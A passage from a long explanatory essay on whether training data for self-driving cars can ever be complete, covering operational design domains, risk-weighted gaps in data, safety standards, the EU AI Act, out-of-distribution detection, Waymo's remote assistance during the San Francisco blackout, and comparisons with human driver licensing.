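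Engineers who control the surroundings can also fix a problem by changing them. If a warehouse robot misreads a worn floor marker, they can replace the marker, whereas Waymo can't redesign a city's road signs. It is also usually safe to stop everything at a controlled site, though a stopped haul truck costs the mine money. On a public road, a stopped robotaxi can block an ambulance or cause a collision behind it.

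None of these places is completely closed. Rain can wash out a haul road, a parcel can fall off a warehouse shelf, and people sometimes climb the fence beside a railway. But such events are few enough, and different enough from normal operation, that a simple rule can deal with most of them. Almost anything unexpected on a metro track is a reason to stop the train. This may be why Wiesbrock chose automatic train operation to demonstrate his catalogue of everything that can occur in an ODD.

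The imaginary shuttle lies between a metro and a robotaxi. Its operator could move it closer to the metro by giving it a separate lane with kerbs and gates at the crossings. The data would then have much less to cover, but the operator would have built something close to a tramway.

### Limits that matter to the model

People write ODDs in terms meaningful to them, such as rain, darkness and road type. In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, a position paper from the University of York, Ryan and McDermid argue that these may not be the terms that affect how a neural network performs. A conventional component might work between two temperatures, and a simple sensor can check whether the temperature is in range. But a network receives arrays of numbers, and it may fail where a person sees nothing unusual.

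Their example is a photograph of a building with street art on it, which a widely used object detector labels as a bus. The scene could be a city street on a clear day, well inside any robotaxi's ODD. No attribute in the table, such as weather, light or road type, would exclude it. Conversely, fog may be hard for people but cause a particular network little trouble.

Ryan and McDermid warn that refining the human description and collecting more data for it will "at best" close a few more gaps, while giving developers false confidence. They would rather examine the trained network to find where it actually works. Engineers could then try to make the rest of the system compensate for the gaps, and retrain the network only when a gap was dangerous and they had no better remedy. Ryan and McDermid admit that they don't know how feasible this is. Someone would have to translate the network's internal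 categories into conditions that a safety engineer can use, and might have to do it again after each retraining. One misread mural is enough to show that a system can meet unfamiliar inputs while staying inside its written ODD, though it does not show how common such failures are.

A team at the German Aerospace Center has tried to avoid the problem of writing the list by hand. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, start from recordings and work out the ODD afterwards. Each recorded condition is a point in a space of measured quantities, such as speed and altitude. The method gives each point i a score αᵢ(x), which is 1 at the recorded condition itself and falls towards 0 with distance. It then combines the scores for any new condition x:

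α(x) = 1 − ∏ (1 − αᵢ(x)).

If one recorded condition gives x a score of 0.6, another gives it 0.5 and the rest are too far away to matter, the combined score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. x counts as inside the ODD if its combined score reaches a threshold. The engineers use held-out recordings to set this threshold so that it wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of future conditions of the same kind. They can also supply conditions known to be outside the ODD, and the method narrows the scores around nearby points until those conditions fall below a limit. The result is a smooth version of the small balls that Bendale and Boult draw around training examples.

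Christensen and colleagues tested the method on two experimental systems whose true ODDs were known. Both systems help aircraft avoid collisions, one by changing height and the other by turning. At every threshold, more than 99% of the test conditions that the method placed inside the ODD belonged there. But with the threshold set to exclude at most 10% of future conditions, the method included only 59% of the true ODD's test conditions for the first system and 46% for the second. The 10% limit applies to conditions that arise in the same way as the recorded ones, whereas the researchers deliberately tested parts of the ODD that the recordings barely covered.

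In another test, the team removed a region from the data for the height-changing system and checked whether the method would leave it out of the ODD. The tightest boundary without dents around the remaining points wrongly included 55% of the test conditions from the missing region. The new method included 4.2%, or 0.55% after the engineers marked conditions from that region as known exclusions. The method therefore tends to exclude gaps between recordings, whereas an ODD written as a list of separate ranges would include them. For example, a list that allows speeds up to 40 miles an hour and rain up to a certain intensity allows both at once, even if the data contain no fast driving in heavy rain.

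An ODD derived in this way seems to settle the question of completeness, since the data cover it by construction. Some engineers interviewed by Heyn and colleagues had complained that the ODD depended on the available data; this method makes that dependence deliberate. However, the resulting ODD shows where data are dense, which is different from where the system is safe. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that it includes unsafe conditions that occur in the recordings and excludes safe ones that do not. They regard the result as one piece of evidence for a safety case.

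The method also depends on which quantities someone chose to measure. This is a small problem for collision avoidance, where a few numbers describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, but a street is harder to describe that way. If a robotaxi's log records speed, rain and light but not the depth of water on the road, a street flooded by a burst water main can occupy the same point as a dry one.

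## Can data be complete enough relative to the consequences?

Restricting the ODD reduces the number of conditions that training data have to cover. Another reply to the open-world argument is that some conditions will always be missing from the data, but the car can still be acceptably safe if those gaps add little enough expected harm.

### A limit on expected harm

Let p(x) be the probability that a car meets condition type x in a given mile, and s(x) the average number of deaths per encounter. If the car usually handles the condition correctly, s(x) will be small even when a mistake would be fatal. The expected harm from everything the data leave out is

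R = Σ p(x) s(x), summed over all types x that the data do not cover.

The data are complete enough if R is below some limit L. The sum R is a risk-weighted missing mass, with deaths as the weight. A fuller version would also count injuries.

Suppose the limit is one death per billion miles, about a tenth of the rate for human drivers in the United States. Two imaginary datasets show how the test works:

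| | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| What is missing | 10,000 nearly harmless types, such as inflatable figures outside car dealerships | One type: a person lying in the road at night |
| How often the car meets a missing type | Once every 100 miles | Once every 10 million miles |
| Average deaths per encounter | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2 |
| Expected deaths per billion miles | 0.1 | 50 |
| Result | Passes | Fails |

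Dataset A has 10,000 times as many missing types as dataset B and 100,000 times the missing mass. But the gap in dataset B causes 500 times as much expected harm, and would by itself cause deaths at more than four times the human rate. If dataset B's makers knew which single condition was missing, they could fix the problem by collecting examples of it.

### Residual risk in the standards

Car industry standards already define safety in roughly this way. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. SOTIF adopts both definitions. A risk is unreasonable if people would judge it unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts", so engineers cannot work out L from driving data alone.

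SOTIF also accepts residual risk if it is low enough. Reichenbächer and colleagues point out that the standard requires engineers to distinguish the condition that triggers a fault from the situation in which the fault can hurt someone, and to allow for any statistical link between the two. This requirement affects how engineers calculate p(x).

Suppose low sun blinds a car's camera in 1% of miles, and children are crossing the road in 1% of miles. If these were independent, both would happen in one mile in 10,000. But if children mostly walk to school when the winter sun is low, the sun might blind the camera in 20% of the miles with children. Both would then happen in one mile in 500, and the expected harm would be 20 times as high.

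Koopman and Widen, a law professor, write in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that car makers tend to reduce the risk from each hazard separately, and that ISO 26262 does not explicitly require them to calculate the total. Leaving out the total could be a serious mistake when the tail is heavy. If 100,000 conditions each carried a thousandth of the acceptable risk, every one would pass on its own, but together they would add up to 100 times the acceptable risk. Under UL 4600, safety is judged by the vehicle's overall risk, and the standard strongly recommends adding up the individual risks.

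### Working back from harm to data

If consequences determine which gaps matter, engineers can start from the harms they want to prevent and work out what data they need. In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), Burton and a co-author at Fraunhofer IKS build this into the development of a learned system. They add a safety analysis to the usual cycle of collecting data, training and testing, and use its results to decide what to collect next. For dataset B, the process might go as follows:

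1. The engineers start with a harm, such as the car running over a person.
2. They ask what the car would have to do wrong. It might drive on because it had not detected anyone in its path.
3. They look for weaknesses that could cause this, and find that the detector relies on people being upright.
4. They write a requirement that the detector must find people in any posture, early enough for the car to stop, with a stated maximum failure rate.
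5. They collect images of people lying, sitting and crouching in the road, by day and by night, and keep some of them for testing.
6. They retrain and test the detector. If it still fails too often, they compensate elsewhere in the car, for instance with a second sensor.

Starting with harms helps because there are far fewer kinds of harm than kinds of condition. Koopman and Widen report that Cruise tried to portray the dragging of the pedestrian in San Francisco as an unforeseeable freak event. They reply that a car that has just hit someone should not move until it has located that person, a requirement that applies however the person got there.

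The third step is more open-ended because engineers who never think of posture may not test for it, and then the detector's reliance on upright people will stay hidden. Hazard analysis helps find dangerous gaps, but it can't show that none are left.

### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

European lawmakers also had to choose between literal completeness and a weaker standard. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement. Article 10(3) of the European Commission's 2021 proposal, reprinted in the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)*, required their datasets to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". If the open-world argument is right, nobody could have shown that data for an open environment met this requirement. But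 the proposal was inconsistent. One of its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, tied completeness to the system's intended purpose, and Article 9 allowed residual risk that was "judged acceptable".

The adopted law requires less. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, datasets must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete", all in view of the intended purpose. Lawmakers also narrowed the duty to look for gaps. The proposal required developers to identify "any possible data gaps", which would include gaps nobody can think of, but the final text covers only relevant gaps that prevent compliance with the Act.

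"To the best extent possible" concerns what a developer can achieve, not expected harm. A dataset with one lethal gap might therefore comply if nobody could reasonably have filled it, while another might fall short because its developer left out harmless conditions that would have been easy to include. Consequences matter mainly under the separate rules on risk management.

Article 10 does not yet apply to any system. It was originally due to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems on August 2, 2026, according to the National Law Review, but an amending regulation that entered into force on July 27 postponed that date. The amended text, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then generally have to comply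 only if their makers significantly change the design. The European Parliament and Council adopted the amendments partly because the technical standards meant to help developers comply are late, according to the recitals of their *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

Even after those dates, Article 10 will not apply directly to robotaxis, because only a few of the AI Act's other articles apply to products under certain other EU laws, including those on the approval of motor vehicles. However, the amendments let member states allow road tests of such products to check whether they meet the Act's requirements, including those on data.

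### The unknown terms in the sum

The obvious objection to the consequence-weighted test is that R includes conditions nobody has thought of. Engineers can estimate p(x) and s(x) for a condition, such as a person lying in the road, only after someone has thought of it. According to the open-world argument, nobody can list the missing conditions, and the new test seems to require their probabilities and severities as well.

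Engineers don't need every term, though, if they can put an upper limit on the total. Suppose the missing mass is at most M, and no missing type causes more than s_max deaths per encounter on average. Then

R ≤ M × s_max.

Good–Turing methods can put an upper limit on M. For the log of a million one-mile segments discussed earlier, the missing mass was at most 0.134% with 95% confidence. But if every encounter with a missing condition could kill one person, the upper limit on R is 1.3 million deaths per billion miles, which is useless because any car would meet it.

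Engineers also can't safely infer s_max from the conditions they know. Encountering a thousand unfamiliar but harmless objects doesn't show that the next one will be harmless, just as buying a million Powerball tickets without winning the jackpot doesn't show how large the jackpot is. Engineers need some other reason to believe that the harm is limited.

### Limiting harm by design

One such reason is that a vehicle's speed, mass and braking limit how hard it can hit someone, whatever caused the mistake. A car travelling at 30 miles an hour that starts braking at 6 metres per second squared when it is 10 metres from an obstacle will hit it at about 17 miles an hour. At 20 miles an hour, the car would stop with more than 3 metres to spare. The calculation does not depend on what the obstacle is, so it holds even for something nobody has seen before.

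A vehicle's weight matters most when the vehicle is lighter than a person. If a 2-tonne car hits a 75-kilogram adult and the two then move together, the person reaches 96% of the car's initial speed. With a 1-tonne car the figure is 93%, so making cars lighter would hardly help pedestrians. A 20-kilogram delivery robot would bring the person to only 21% of its initial speed, which might be 4 miles an hour. If engineers could show that no encounter with such a robot had more than a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone, a missing mass of 0.134% would limit R to 1.3 deaths per billion miles. This is only slightly above the limit in the example, even though the robot's makers would have no list of the missing conditions.

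A car's braking helps only if it starts in time. Burton and his co-author suggest simplifying the safety requirement for a pedestrian detector to detecting all obstacles, human or not. The detector's makers would no longer need data covering everything a pedestrian can look like, but they would still need evidence that the car detects dark, low or soft objects.

Physical limits on impact also don't prevent harm that comes from something other than a collision. The Cruise car injured the woman further while pulling over, a floodwater current can carry away a stopped car, and a stationary robotaxi can delay an ambulance. On a freeway, driving at 15 miles an hour would itself be dangerous. Designing for low harm is therefore a strong answer for delivery robots and slow shuttles, but a weak one for robotaxis at normal traffic speeds.

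### Upper limits from operating experience

Operators can also bound R without working out its parts. In Kalra and Paddock's method, enough representative miles without a death put an upper limit on a fleet's total death rate, which R cannot exceed.

Showing with 95% confidence that R is below one death per billion miles would take 3 billion miles without a death, ten times the distance Waymo had driven by October 2026. This evidence is not available before launch, and software updates and new driving conditions would weaken it.

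### Stating the uncertainty and reducing it

Burton and his co-author instead state what the safety case does not establish and improve the case over time. In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, they call a learned system acceptably safe if it violates its safety requirements rarely enough, with inputs weighted by how often they occur in the ODD. They point out that nobody can know those frequencies perfectly for automated driving, so any measured failure rate is an approximation. The difference between the measured rate and the true rate is part of what they call assurance uncertainty.

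They sort this uncertainty into four levels taken from the economist Dow's work on uncertainty. The examples here apply the levels to the person lying in the road.

| Level | What is uncertain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What will happen, even if the probabilities are known | How many such people the fleet will meet next year |
| 2 | The estimated probability | How often the detector misses them, given a test on 500 images |
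| 3 | Whether the evidence is complete and relevant | Whether staged images resemble real cases |
| 4 | Whether anyone understands the situation well enough to know what to measure | Whether an unlisted factor, such as a blanket over the person, makes the detector fail |

More test images reduce the uncertainty at level 2 but do little at level 4, where the open-world argument applies and often only qualitative judgement is possible. The article accepts that ignorance at level 4 cannot be resolved from within the system, and that someone with other knowledge has to supply what is missing. It therefore recommends restricting where the system operates until the evidence improves.

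After release, the operator uses reports from the field to update the safety case. If the reports support the case's assumptions, the operator can relax some restrictions. If they contradict those assumptions, the operator may have to restrict the system or withdraw it until there is a new safety argument, much as Waymo did on freeways. Developers also have to show that an update that improves one behavior does not make another unacceptably worse. Waymo's August 2025 update failed in this way, and its cars afterward drove past stopped school buses.

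This approach accounts for the possibility of unknown conditions, but it does not show that R was below the limit when the car went into service. Koopman and Widen see the same difficulty in SOTIF, which allows for improvement after release but presumes that a car is free of unreasonable risk at release. They prefer UL 4600, which lets a manufacturer admit considerable doubt about its expectation that the risk is acceptable, but requires it to track safety indicators and correct problems as they appear. Meanwhile, other road users bear the risk that the expectation is wrong.

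### When the total is low but the car is still unsafe

Koopman and Widen think safety takes more than a low total risk, so even a reliable estimate of R would not satisfy them. They imagine a driving system that halves road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. If pedestrians made up 20 of every 100 deaths before, they would make up 40 of every 50 afterwards. Many people would reject such a system even though it saves lives overall.

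The same problem can arise from gaps in training data. Suppose a dataset contains no wheelchair users, and the car meets one in the road every 100,000 miles. If the car kills one in every 200,000 wheelchair users it meets, this gap adds only 0.05 deaths per billion miles to R, and the dataset passes easily. But if the car kills other pedestrians in only one encounter in 20 million, wheelchair users face 100 times the risk. The rarer a group is on the road, the less its deaths add to R. A separate limit for each group would fix this, but only for groups that someone had thought to include. Article 10(3) of the AI Act partly addresses this by requiring datasets to have appropriate statistical properties for the groups of people on whom a system will be used.

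Other problems barely show up in a count of deaths. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work, none of which was confirmed to have hurt anyone. A car programmed to roll slowly through stop signs would break the law even if this reduced rear-end collisions. According to Koopman and Widen, American regulators have not historically judged vehicles by their net effect on safety. NHTSA looks for specific defects, which is why Waymo had to recall its cars over how they behaved around school buses, even though it reported no collisions from the fault.

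They therefore propose to define acceptable safety as meeting a set of constraints. These would usually include a limit on total risk, alongside limits on harm to particular groups, legal duties and rules of behaviour. This adds requirements, some of which may be unknown when a car is released because courts and regulators have not yet decided every question.

However, some constraints are easier to apply to unforeseen conditions than a risk calculation is. In one of Koopman and Widen's examples, a car should leave the traffic lane when a fire engine with its lights and siren on is nearby, whatever collision risk the car's software calculates. Engineers can adopt this rule without estimating how often fire engines appear or how much harm a delay would cause, although the car still has to recognise the fire engine.

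## Can recognising unfamiliar conditions replace complete data?

A self-driving car trained on data with no fire engines might still respond sensibly to one if it could detect that the vehicle was unlike anything in those data. It could slow down, stop, or ask a person what to do. According to this reply to the open-world argument, the data need not cover every condition, as long as the system can recognise an unfamiliar input and respond to it safely. Inputs unlike those the training data represent are called out-of-distribution (OOD), and the methods for recognising them are called OOD detection.

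### Scoring how unfamiliar an input is

Most detectors score each input and raise an alarm if the score crosses a threshold, as Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) explain in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*. A common score is the network's largest softmax probability, which serves as its confidence, and the detector raises an alarm when that confidence is low.

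Another common score is a distance. Shortly before its final step, a network has reduced each image to a list of numbers called features. The Mahalanobis distance D measures how far these lie from the average of the nearest class, relative to how much that class usually varies. For two uncorrelated features f₁ and f₂,

D² = ((f₁ − μ₁)/σ₁)² + ((f₂ − μ₂)/σ₂)²,

where μ is the class average of a feature and σ its standard deviation.

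A hypothetical network has only two classes, pedestrians with average features (0, 0) and cyclists with average features (4, 0). Each feature has a standard deviation of 1 in both classes, and the probability of a class is proportional to exp(−D²/2), where D is the distance from the input's features to that class's average. One detector raises an alarm when the network's confidence is below 90%, and another does so when the distance to the nearest average is above 3.

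| Object | In the training data? | Features | Confidence | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pedestrian | Yes | (0.5, 0.5) | 99.8% | 0.7 |
| Person pushing a bicycle | Yes | (2, 0.5) | 50% | 2.1 |
| Inflatable figure | No | (−1, 8) | Over 99.9% | 8.1 |
| Electric-scooter rider | No | (0.3, −0.4) | 99.9% | 0.5 |

The confidence detector flags only the person pushing a bicycle, who is ambiguous but familiar, and the distance detector flags only the inflatable figure. Both miss the scooter rider, whose features fall among those of pedestrians.

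Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, found the same kinds of error in real networks. Networks gave low confidence to familiar photographs that showed several things at once. A network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks could separate its classes without learning what distinguishes cats from dogs, so a distance score was barely better than chance at identifying dogs as unfamiliar. Li and colleagues argue that there is no simple fix, because a network learns only the features that help it tell its own classes apart.

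### Missed novelties and false alarms

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more unfamiliar objects. Suppose the car in the example sees 1,000 pedestrians and cyclists an hour, with features that follow a bell curve around each class average. A distance threshold of 2 would produce about 120 false alarms an hour, and a threshold of 3 about eight. A threshold of 4 would produce one every four or five hours, but the detector would miss any unfamiliar object at a distance of 3.5.

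A detector can raise false alarms and still miss most unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues tested 14 image classifiers with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. On average, confidence-type scores still missed more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones. Rejecting the other 5% of familiar images would mean 50 false alarms an hour in the example.

Engineers can control the false-alarm rate using only familiar data, which they have in large quantities. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) describes how to set a threshold that keeps this rate below a chosen limit with a chosen level of confidence. Even a simple method is fairly precise. A detector set to a 10% rate on 10,000 familiar images will usually have a true rate between 9.4% and 10.6%, according to a formula that Novello and colleagues use. Engineers have no such guarantee for missed novelties, because it would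 require a representative sample of things nobody has met yet.

### When a system can learn to recognise the unfamiliar

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024, extending their 2022 conference paper) ask in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* when such detection can be learned. They require an algorithm trained only on familiar examples to approach the performance of the best possible detector as the number of examples grows. It must do so for any unfamiliar inputs within a stated range of possibilities.

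Fang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do this if the range is unrestricted, since familiar and unfamiliar inputs may overlap. Even without overlap, detectors built from standard fully connected networks can learn the task only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but there are so many possible images that this is of little practical help. They conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

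Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) give a later, more encouraging result in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They show that detection can be learned if every unfamiliar input lies more than some known distance τ from every familiar one. The detector accepts anything within τ of a training example and raises an alarm for everything else. It never misses a novelty, because nothing that close to a familiar input is unfamiliar. It raises many false alarms at first, but fewer as the examples fill in the familiar region. Garov and Chaudhuri also prove that without this gap, no algorithm always succeeds, even if the two kinds of input never overlap.

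The theory is most helpful for obvious novelties, such as an elephant on a road, which may well be far from anything in the data. It is least helpful when familiar objects combine into a situation that needs a different response. Koopman's portable stop sign, for example, is close to the data because it looks so much like a fixed one.

Missing data cause problems even when detection works perfectly. If 0.05% of miles contain a missing condition, as in the earlier example, a fleet driving a million miles a day would have to handle 500 alarms a day. With a heavy tail of rare conditions, that number would fall slowly as the company collected more data.

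### The detector needs data too

Engineers choose a detector's features, threshold and test cases using finite data. A critic can therefore ask whether those data cover every kind of novelty, which applies the open-world argument to the detector itself.

In a small demonstration, Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, and added an "other" class with pictures of cups and skyscrapers. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the "other" class, but was not accurate with hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than cups. The review by Hodge and colleagues describes a more capable model, trained on images and text, that detected unfamiliar images with over 90% accuracy even when they were similar to familiar ones. However, it had to be given the names of the unfamiliar classes, and a team that can name a missing class can usually collect pictures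 of it.

Hodge and colleagues surveyed methods for detecting unfamiliar conditions at every stage from data collection to monitoring on the road. They recommend detection as part of a safety case but warn against treating "unfamiliar" as a synonym for "unsafe". A car may handle a strange object well, and it may fail on a traffic sign that was in its training data but that its network never learned properly. They also want other monitors, because being right 99% of the time doesn't guarantee safety if the other 1% leads to serious hazards. Waymo's school-bus failures illustrate the difference between unfamiliar and unsafe, since the cars had detected the buses and nothing was unfamiliar.

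An imperfect detector can still be worth having. It has an easier task than the driving system, because it needn't identify an object or choose a manoeuvre for it. Let R again be the expected harm per mile from missing conditions, and m the share of it that comes from encounters the detector misses. If the car responds to q alarms per mile, and each response causes harm c on average, the expected harm becomes

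mR + qc.

Suppose R is 50 deaths per billion miles and m is 10%, so five deaths remain. If the car stops for an alarm once every 1,000 miles, it makes a million such stops in a billion miles. If one stop in 10 million kills someone, the stops add 0.1 deaths, and the detector cuts the total from 50 to 5.1. If one stop in 100,000 kills someone, the stops add ten deaths and cause most of those that remain.

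The weak point is m, because a detector that uses the driving network's own features is likely to miss the novelties that the network confuses with something familiar, and these can be the most dangerous ones. Engineers therefore can't apply a miss rate measured on easy novelties to R.

### Asking a person for help

Robotaxi companies already depend on a version of this reply. When a Waymo's software cannot settle how to proceed, the car automatically contacts remote staff, who advise it without taking control, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). In his 2026 essay, Koopman writes that the industry has in effect "admitted defeat" on training for every edge case and now uses people to supply common sense. He has no objection if companies do this safely. He does object to describing it as optional advice, because he thinks robotaxis are not currently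 viable for general use without it. In his view, its safety depends on four things:

1. **The car has to know when to ask.** Koopman considers this far from solved, because learned systems tend to be over-confident about edge cases.
2. **The assistant has to understand the situation.** This may mean reviewing what happened before the call, such as whether a person on the ground was hit or merely tripped.
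3. **The assistant needs enough time and control.** Understanding a scene can take tens of seconds, and company policy may forbid moving the car remotely.
4. **The assistant has to make few mistakes.** If a car asks whether a light is red and gets the wrong answer, it can't be expected to know better.

Koopman argues that every robotaxi incident in the news is a failure of one of these four. The school-bus cases fit only if the first includes asking for help in a familiar scene that the car is about to get wrong, and OOD detection can't do that.

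The third requirement limits what remote help can do. A car travelling at 30 miles an hour covers about 270 metres in 20 seconds, so a remote assistant can't prevent an imminent collision. The car has to make itself safe before waiting for help, possibly alongside many other cars.

### San Francisco without traffic lights

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm it was safe to go, and waited for the answer.

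According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission, its cars detected the first dark traffic signals at about noon and had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests began to far exceed their usual volume, and answers slowed. Some cars waited at junctions for answers, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

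Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymos operated in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of being unable to proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in the rest. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, writes of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that appears to be the number of stops, an average of about two per car. Waymo says some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

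Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), which covered a city hearing in March. A hypothetical calculation shows how such a team can be adequate on most days but fail when many cars need help at once. If each request took 30 seconds, 70 operators could answer 140 a minute. If each of the 3,000 cars asked for help once an hour, they would send 50 requests a minute. If 800 of them started asking every five minutes, the total would rise to about 197, and the queue would initially grow by nearly 60 a minute.

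The team's size is a bigger problem because many cars can need help at once. Koopman writes in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* that "computer drivers all react the same way", and even if 98% of 1,000 robotaxis coped, 20 would be stuck at the same time. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

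The cars had recognised the dark signals and had a rule for them, so more examples of dark signals might have helped only by reducing the requests for confirmation. Waymo had introduced those requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. After the outage, it gave the cars information about regional outages so that they would cross more decisively, and set up an alert for sudden rises in requests. The first change resembles raising a detector's threshold, because fewer cars will wait for help they don't need, but a car that does need help may be less likely to request it.

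### Why stopping is not always safe

The delays affected people outside the cars. SFCTA reports that at least three Waymos hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. According to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, the city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Since July 2026, a state law has required companies to connect such callers to a person within 30 seconds.

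In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith argues that the definition of a minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard that excludes pausing in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not. He would arguably put a system that waits there for help in level 3 of the industry's classification, which relies on a person to take over, rather than level 4, which has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself.

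Where a car can safely stop depends on its surroundings. A kerbside space is usually suitable, while a level crossing, a freeway lane or the entrance to a fire station is not. A car that stops because it cannot understand the scene must therefore still recognise enough of it to stop safely. Engineers can reduce this difficulty by having the car keep track of safe places as it drives, but a flood or a crowd can make those places unsafe too.

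Stopping also gets harder when many cars do it at once. Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others during the blackout, so remote assistants might have needed to move them in a particular order. He points out that a power cut could also disable the wireless networks that carry the cars' requests for help, leaving even a large remote team unable to respond.

Koopman proposes a full rehearsal of such an emergency in San Francisco, similar to the exercises that American airports must hold every three years. A rehearsal could reveal a wrong phone number or an overloaded hotline before a real earthquake. But it would test the company's assumptions only about the emergency its planners chose, and a different emergency might still expose other mistaken assumptions.

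## Human drivers are licensed without completeness, so why ask it of machines?

When a robotaxi asks a remote assistant about a strange scene, nobody has checked that the assistant has met every road condition either. The same is true of everyone with a driving licence. The parity argument starts from this fact:

1. Nobody proves that a new driver's experience covers every condition on the road.
2. A short test samples a few conditions, and those who pass may drive almost anywhere.
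3. Society accepts the risk that results.
4. Therefore anyone who rejects an equally safe machine because its data are incomplete is applying a double standard.

Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of American state highway safety offices, similarly complains in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people have expected automated vehicles to be flawless while "quietly accepting" the deaths that human drivers cause.

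The first two steps are true. The conclusion is right that machines shouldn't have to demonstrate completeness, since no human driver could. But it doesn't follow that a machine should get a licence on the same evidence as a person, because the driving test is only a small part of the evidence we have about people.

### What a driving test checks

In Britain, learners first take a theory test with 50 multiple-choice questions and 14 video clips in which they must spot developing hazards. The practical test lasts about 40 minutes. The examiner checks the candidate's eyesight, asks two questions about vehicle safety, watches general driving and one reversing exercise, and has the candidate follow a satnav or road signs for part of the route. Candidates pass if they make no serious or dangerous faults and no more than 15 minor ones.

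A driving licence covers roads and conditions that the test rarely or never includes. The examiner doesn't take the candidate onto a motorway, rarely sees them drive after dark, and calls off the test in snow, ice or thick fog.

The driving test alone is too small a sample to justify letting a stranger drive. If a candidate drives 12 miles without a serious fault, the method Kalra and Paddock used for fatal crashes gives 95% confidence only that the candidate makes fewer than one serious fault every four miles.

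Other safeguards support the test. British drivers must be at least 17 and lose their licence if they get six penalty points within two years of passing. American states and several other countries use graduated licences, which typically begin with supervised practice and then restrict night driving and young passengers. Drivers must carry insurance, can go to prison for dangerous driving, and risk being hurt in their own crashes.

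The strongest evidence about how a newly licensed person will drive comes from earlier drivers. Millions of people have passed similar tests, and governments have decades of figures on how often they crash, so an examiner only needs to check whether a candidate is roughly like them. A new driving system has no comparable group of predecessors, so passing the same test would be much weaker evidence of how it will drive afterwards.

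### Where the comparison breaks down

A 17-year-old also brings years of general knowledge to the test. The examiner doesn't check whether the candidate can tell a bus from a painting of one, or knows that a person lying under a car needs help. Almost everyone who can pass the test knows these things. A machine might pass without this knowledge, and it would then get credit for abilities that nobody had tested.

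This makes it risky to judge machines by the mistakes people make. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types in federal reports on automated vehicles with the mix in police reports on human drivers. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up less than half as large a share of automated-vehicle crashes as of human ones. The same was true of single-vehicle crashes under most of the definitions Jang tried. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, the automated vehicle was stationary 65% of the time, compared with 6% for human-driven vehicles in the same position. These figures don't show that the machines caused the crashes, and automated vehicles could have a different mix of crashes but fewer overall. But a test designed around common human errors could miss the errors that matter for machines.

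Mistakes are also more correlated in a fleet than among human drivers, because the fleet's cars share software. Suppose a condition occurs once in a million miles and human drivers mishandle it one time in 100. Over 5 million miles a week, they would mishandle it about once every 20 weeks. Now suppose a fleet drives the same distance, and its software has a 1% chance of containing a fault that makes every car mishandle the condition. The expected number of failures is the same, but the fleet will have either none or about five a week, and a regulator has to approve it without knowing which.

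Defenders of parity have two good answers. Human licensing already tolerates a lot of risk, since new drivers crash often. A company can also easily notice five failures a week across its fleet and send a repair to every car within days, whereas teenagers learn very little from another teenager's crash.

In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman accepts that society tolerates young drivers but doubts that this justifies accepting similar machines. He imagines a city in which every car drives like an average 18-year-old. The cars have no specific defect that a regulator could order the company to fix, but they miss subtle clues and rely too much on quick reactions. Real 18-year-olds are a small share of drivers, they mature within a few years, and more experienced drivers often compensate for their mistakes. If all traffic drove like 18-year-olds, the roads could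 become much more dangerous.

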